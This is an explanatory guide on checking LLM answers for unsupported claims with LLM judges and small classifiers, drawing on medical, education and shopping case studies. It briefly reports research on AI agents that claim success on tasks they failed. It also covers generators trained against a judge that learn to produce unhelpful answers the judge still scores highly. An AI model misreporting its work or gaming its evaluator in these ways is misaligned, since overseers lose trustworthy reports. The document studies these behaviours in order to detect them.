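The test questions should stay the same from one release to the next, so that a change in the failure rate comes from the generator. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine does this for ChatEHR, a system that lets language models work with patients' records. Each fixed task, such as finding patients who may need hospice care, has its own test set with clinician-checked answers. Staff rerun the set whenever a provider updates or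 retires the model behind the task. ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything, which no test set can cover, so Stanford analyzed a 10% sample of those conversations.

Checking a sample of answers is enough to track the rate of unsupported detail, but it doesn't stop faulty answers from reaching customers. If the returns assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 300 are faulty, a judge that checks a tenth of them leaves about 270 of the faulty ones unchecked. To prevent this, the judge has to check every answer while the customer waits, which rules out some judges. Hyperscribe, an assistant that works during medical appointments, uses no reasoning models in its live steps. Its developers wanted predictable delays and accepted that quality might suffer, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026).

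Running simple filters before the LLM judge reduces both delay and cost. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes an extreme case, a system that watches computer networks for attacks. Simple detectors pick out 4,732 signals from 422,509 events a day, and the software combines and ranks these so that only 85 alerts go to a language model. The returns assistant can't filter so heavily, because nearly every answer about the policy contains claims that could be wrong. But it can skip the check for greetings and for answers that repeat an approved text word for word.

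Filtering by predicted risk saves less and loses some accuracy. The software in *HalluScan* (2026) sends 40% of answers to a cheap entailment classifier and the rest to methods that have the generator answer several times. This cuts the average cost by a factor of about 1.7, but the chance of rating a faulty answer as more suspect than a sound one falls from 0.69 to 0.63 (guessing would give 0.5).

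A small classifier can be better than an LLM judge at catching a known kind of fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for AI agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. On one benchmark, when each method could flag 5% of the cases, a simple text classifier caught 51% of the false reports and the strongest LLM judge caught 6%. The classifier took about a millisecond per case, and the judge took four seconds. The classifier had been trained on examples of this fault, so it could easily miss a new kind.

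### Cost and delay at 10,000 answers a day

In the network-security system, a call to a small flash-lite model cost about $0.0008 and took 0.9 seconds. A call to Gemini 4 cost about $0.009 and took 6.1 seconds. The table applies these figures to the returns assistant, assuming that the small model flags 15% of answers and that answers contain four claims on average.

| Arrangement | Model cost per day | Delay if the customer waits |
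|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 reads a 5% sample afterwards | $4.50 | None |
| Small model reads every answer | $8 | 0.9 seconds |
| Small model reads every answer, Gemini 4 rechecks its flags | $21.50 | 0.9 seconds, or 7 seconds for rechecked answers |
| Gemini 4 reads every answer | $90 | 6.1 seconds |
| Gemini 4 checks every claim in a separate call | $360 | About 6 seconds if the calls run at the same time |

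A longer source can raise the cost of each judge call. Suki AI makes software that writes medical notes from recorded appointments, and its judges read the whole transcript. *Objectify, Don't Delete*, by Suki AI's Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), reports a cost of $5.90 per 1,000 notes for one judge call per note with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four narrower calls per note cost $24.71 per 1,000 notes. At 10,000 notes a day, the daily cost would be $59 or $247.

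Staff time costs far more than running the judge. The judge in the earlier example flags 1,046 of 10,000 answers, and about three in four of its flags are false alarms. If a person earning $30 an hour spends three minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes 52 hours of staff time a day and costs about $1,570. That is 17 times the cost of having Gemini 4 read every answer, so a team usually saves more by reducing false alarms than by finding a cheaper judge.

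### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, which millions of teachers use. Its judges read answers after users have seen them and pass flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate this work. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

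The study covers 21 judges, each looking for one fault. Nearly all of them check student safety, tone, teaching value or the structure of the answer. Only two check for faults similar to unsupported detail, one looking for false facts and the other for ungrounded claims. The study therefore shows how to manage false alarms, but it doesn't measure how well a judge detects unsupported detail.

The team made three kinds of changes and chose a different combination for each judge. For 16 of the judges, the same model now checks an answer up to five times, and the answer fails only if it fails every run. The runs stop as soon as the answer passes one, so most answers need only one run. Answers with mixed verdicts go into a separate, lower-priority record.

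The team also picked the model that worked best for each check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does 12 of the 21, including most of those on tone and writing. GPT-5.4 does eight, including those for arithmetic errors and answers that break off midway, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does one.

Finally, the team softened most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures count. Under ten rubrics, the judge must now pass anything that is a judgment call, and under six it must pass a fault that appears in only one place. Under eleven, the judge now assesses the answer as a whole instead of failing it over a single checklist item. Under the old rubric for flattery, for example, an answer failed if it had three phrases of praise in a short passage, even if it also corrected the student's mistakes. Now it fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

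The effect was measured on two sets of artificial cases. One contains 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shows how often the judges raise a flag. The other contains 570 blatant failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. People reviewed all of these and removed any debatable ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the ordinary answers | 4,002 | 88 |
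| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Blatant failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the exact figures are less certain. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it reports, without a held-out set. It reviewed the 4,002 earlier flags partly with fixed rules, while people read all 88 of the later ones. The judges with the fewest blatant cases caught 12 out of 12, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

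The results also don't separate the effects of the three changes. In an early trial with three judges, going from one run to three reduced the number of flags by about 40%. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics accounted for most of the overall effect.

### What unanimity may cost

Requiring every run to fail an answer doesn't miss faults so obvious that every run flags them. MagicSchool's blatant cases are of this kind, so they can't show what happens to subtler faults. The judge for ungrounded claims flagged 103 ordinary answers (4.15%) before the changes and none afterwards. At least 79 of those flags were false alarms, because the review found only 24 correct flags across all the judges. It is unknown whether the judge would still catch a subtle ungrounded claim.

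An invented example shows the possible loss. Suppose that 200 of the shop's 300 faulty answers have obvious faults, which every run flags. The other 100 have subtle faults, such as a missing "usually", and a run has a 70% chance of flagging each one. Among the 9,700 sound answers, the judge always flags 388 and has a 20% chance of flagging each of another 1,940. A single run then produces the same 270 correct flags and 776 false alarms as in the earlier example.

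| Rule for failing an answer | Obvious faults flagged | Subtle faults flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single run flags it | 200 | 70 | 776 | 26% |
| All of three runs flag it | 200 | 34 | 404 | 37% |
| All of five runs flag it | 200 | 17 | 389 | 36% |
| Any of three runs flags it | 200 | 97 | 1,335 | 18% |

Requiring three flags removes nearly half of the false alarms but also loses half of the subtle faults. Adding two more runs loses another 17 subtle faults and removes only 15 more false alarms, because the judge makes the remaining mistakes every time. Repeating a run can't correct a consistent bias, as Norman and colleagues found with position bias.

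AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends nearly the opposite rule, which is to treat an output as suspect when even a few judges flag it. The judges in its tests passed too many bad outputs, and this rule worked much better than majority voting, which helped only a little. MagicSchool had the reverse problem, with too many good outputs flagged, so a team needs to know which error its judge makes more often before choosing a rule.

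Some of MagicSchool's softened rubrics would suit the returns assistant even less than unanimity, because unsupported detail is often a single claim in a good answer. A judge that ignores faults found in only one place would miss most of it. A safer way to reduce false alarms is to recheck each flagged claim with another model or a different prompt, and have the second judge search the policy for a supporting sentence. People can then read a sample of the claims on which the two checks disagree.

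### Two designs for text with a source

Datadog and vLLM have each published a design for checking live answers against a source. Each is describing its own software and has an interest in presenting it well, and neither reports accuracy on live traffic.

*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes an LLM judge used by Datadog, which sells software for monitoring applications. The judge first lists every point on which the answer and the source disagree, quoting both texts and labeling each point as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can withdraw a point if the quotations turn out to agree. A smaller model then puts the list into a fixed format, and ordinary code works out the verdict. Datadog uses two model calls because a strict format can interfere with a model's reasoning.

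Biswas and Vernier compared this Datadog prompt with one from Patronus AI, running both on the older GPT-4o. On HaluBench, where a model had inserted the errors, the Patronus prompt had slightly better recall (84% against 82%) and precision (89% against 87%). On RAGTruth, where models had made the errors on their own, the Datadog prompt caught 83% of the faulty answers and the Patronus prompt 68%, but 21% of the Datadog prompt's flags were wrong, compared with about 10% for the Patronus prompt.

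Datadog's customers can choose to see only contradictions. The returns shop should also keep the flags for unsupported claims, because the policy doesn't mention the return label, the refund to the card or the 95% approval rate, and so doesn't contradict them.

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, avoids LLM judges. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* presents HaluGate, which consists of three small classifiers that run on ordinary processors:

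1. A filter reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs a fact check. Poems and coding help skip the other steps.
2. A detector compares the answer with the source and marks each unsupported word or part of a word.
3. An entailment model compares each marked passage with the source again. It labels the passage as contradicted, neutral or supported, and the software drops the flag if the label is "supported".

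The full check adds 76 milliseconds in a typical case and 162 in the slowest 1%. Long sources take longer, and the detection step takes about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens. Other small detectors are similarly fast. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured 53 and 81 milliseconds per answer for two sizes of detector on a data-center graphics processor.

The check trades accuracy for speed. vLLM reports that the detector has an F1 score of 59% and misses nearly half of all hallucinations. The entailment model checks only the text the detector has marked, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed hallucinations. vLLM doesn't report the combined accuracy of the three classifiers.

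HaluGate also gives a contradiction a severity of 4 and a neutral passage a severity of 2. A promise of a return label would count as neutral, so a team that acted only on the highest severity would let it through.

vLLM's case against LLM judges is that they take two to five seconds and cost one to three cents per request. Small models now cost less than a tenth of a cent per call, so price matters much less than it did, but HaluGate is still several times faster. A shop could use it as a first filter if it lowered the detector's confidence threshold, so that more doubtful answers went on to an LLM judge.

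### What products report

Most published figures from working products come from medicine. Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries that clinicians requested from ChatEHR between September and December 2025. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 were absent from the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half had at most one. In an earlier pilot, the typical errors involved the order of events, numbers, who had done something, or the overall plan of care.

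At Suki, the judge flagged at least one unsupported sentence in 86% of 1,446 live notes. A pass-or-fail verdict is of little use when so many notes fail, so Gupta and colleagues report the share of unsupported sentences instead. That share was about 6% even in notes that clinicians gave the top rating.

Some of those flags are wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested the judge on 40 reference notes from a public collection, which clinicians labeled sentence by sentence. The judge caught 86% of the sentences the clinicians had marked, but only 21% of its flags matched their labels. After a reviewer went through every disagreement, that share rose to 57%, because the clinicians had missed many faults. The reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, so the true figure may be lower.

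The judge's instructions can affect a failure rate more than the product does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial note-taking products. They found at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, counting omissions as well as unsupported statements. Their judge models had to reject any suspected error that they could reasonably explain away. When one of the models was given a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's prompt.

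User complaints are a poor substitute for a check. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026) studied 150,000 exchanges with a shopping assistant at Trendyol, a large Turkish online marketplace. Dissatisfied users gave "misleading or incorrect" as the reason in 14.2% of cases, while four LLM judges gave it for 39% to 62% of the answers they rejected. Unlike the users, the judges could see the material the assistant had retrieved.

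Users notice missing information more easily than unsupported detail. In a Stanford pilot described in *MedAgentBrief*, physicians reported omissions in 25% of the hospital summaries they gave feedback on, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Few users give feedback; only about 5% of ChatEHR's users did. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, found that feedback on a hospital assistant declined once its use became routine.

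### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer and show a standard message. If the shop blocked every flagged answer, it would stop 270 faulty answers a day but also 776 sound ones. Blocking makes more sense when a claim could do serious harm and a second check has confirmed the fault.

Deleting only the flagged claim keeps the rest of the answer. This works well for the 95% approval rate, which the customer doesn't need. But if the judge wrongly flags "Items must be unused", deleting it could lead a customer to send back worn shoes and have the return refused.

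Running the judge again probably won't reveal the missing condition. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, found that judges were close to chance at noticing what a medical note leaves out. It suggests giving the judge something concrete to look for. The shop could list the conditions that every answer about returns must contain and have the judge check for each one.

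Rewriting a flagged claim from the evidence preserves more of the answer than deleting it. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes this approach in the company's medical note software. One model flags unsupported claims and explains why. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag. In Abridge's example, a patient mentions taking Prozac and then remembers that it was Lexapro, and the system corrects the drug in the draft. Abridge says its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on its own benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. It doesn't say how often the detector flags supported claims or how often the corrections are right.

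A rewrite can introduce another fault, so the software should give the generator the relevant policy sentence, allow changes only to the flagged claim and check the result again. The judge must have the source, because feedback from a judge without it can make answers worse.

Marking a claim as uncertain is quick, and HaluGate can add a warning to the answer or pass a hidden label to other software. But with the shop's judge, about three in four warnings would appear on sound answers, and customers might soon ignore them. If the answer adds "probably" to the claim instead, it also needs to tell the customer that the policy doesn't cover the point.

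A person can settle disputed cases but may trust a polished text too much. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a pilot at NYU Langone Health, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts. *From authoring to editing* notes that published studies of AI note-taking don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors. The shop should show its reviewers each claim next to the policy, and it can add a few known faults to their queue to see how many they catch.

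The best response depends on the label and how serious the fault is. For the returns assistant, the rules could be:

| Finding | Response | Result in answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | Rewrite with the policy's wording | "We usually issue refunds within 10 days" |
| Absent and minor | Delete | The 95% approval rate disappears |
| Absent and severe | Say that the policy doesn't cover the point | Applies to the return label and the refund to the card |
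| Contradicted | Rewrite, and block the answer if it fails again | Does not occur |
| Severe, but the two checks disagree | Send to a person | Does not occur if both checks agree |

### When a team tunes the generator to its judge

A team that keeps changing the generator to reduce flags may end up with answers that pass the check without being more faithful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a strong form of this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small models using a judge's scores as the reward and had a more capable judge score the results independently. When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the independent judge's scores eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

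When the judges used in training reasoned before scoring, the independent judge's scores could rise too. But when the researchers read one high-scoring model's answers, they found that it had learned to produce unhelpful answers that both judges scored highly. Adding a second judge is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

Those experiments rewarded general quality and used far more optimization than an engineer does by editing a prompt a few times. The same thing can still happen on a smaller scale, as in this invented example.

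| Measure | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flags | 10.5% | 5% |
| Answers people find faulty | 3% | 3% |
| Answers with "probably", "may" or a similar hedge | 6% | 20% |
| Supported claims per answer | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People find as many faulty answers as before, although the assistant has improved a lot by the judge's figures. The judge may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more faults. The team can find out which by labeling a new random sample that includes answers the judge passed. Another problem, shown in the last two rows, is that the assistant now hedges more and tells customers less. Counting supported claims and hedges takes little extra work, because the claim-by-claim check already produces the list of claims.

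### When the judge changes

The flag rate can also jump when the generator hasn't changed. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the answers were no worse. Fox and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they gave two models the same strict instruction. One found failures in 27.8% of a sample of notes, and the other in 54.8%.

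To tell whether the judge or the answers changed, the team can rerun the current judge on stored answers from before the jump. If it now flags many more of them, the judge has changed. If its verdicts are the same as before, the new answers are probably different. For this test, the software has to save each answer with its source, the verdict and the exact versions of the judge's model and prompt. Running the judge every day on a small fixed set of sound and faulty answers would quickly reveal most unannounced changes to it.

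If the provider allows it, the team should keep the judge on a fixed model version and compare any new version with the old one on labeled answers before switching. Suppose a new judge raises recall from 90% to 95% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 8% to 12%. If 3% of answers are faulty, the flagged share would rise from 10.5% to 14.5%, even though the assistant's answers had not gotten worse. The team can run both judges on the same live answers for a week and start a new line on its chart when it switches.

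The comparison should include subtle faults as well as blatant ones. A set like MagicSchool's 570 cases can show that a new judge still catches obvious failures, but a judge could score 100% on it and still miss every answer that drops a "usually" from the source. The team should repeat the test when it changes the judge's prompt, the splitter or the way the software prepares the source. It should also label new answers after a major change to the generator.
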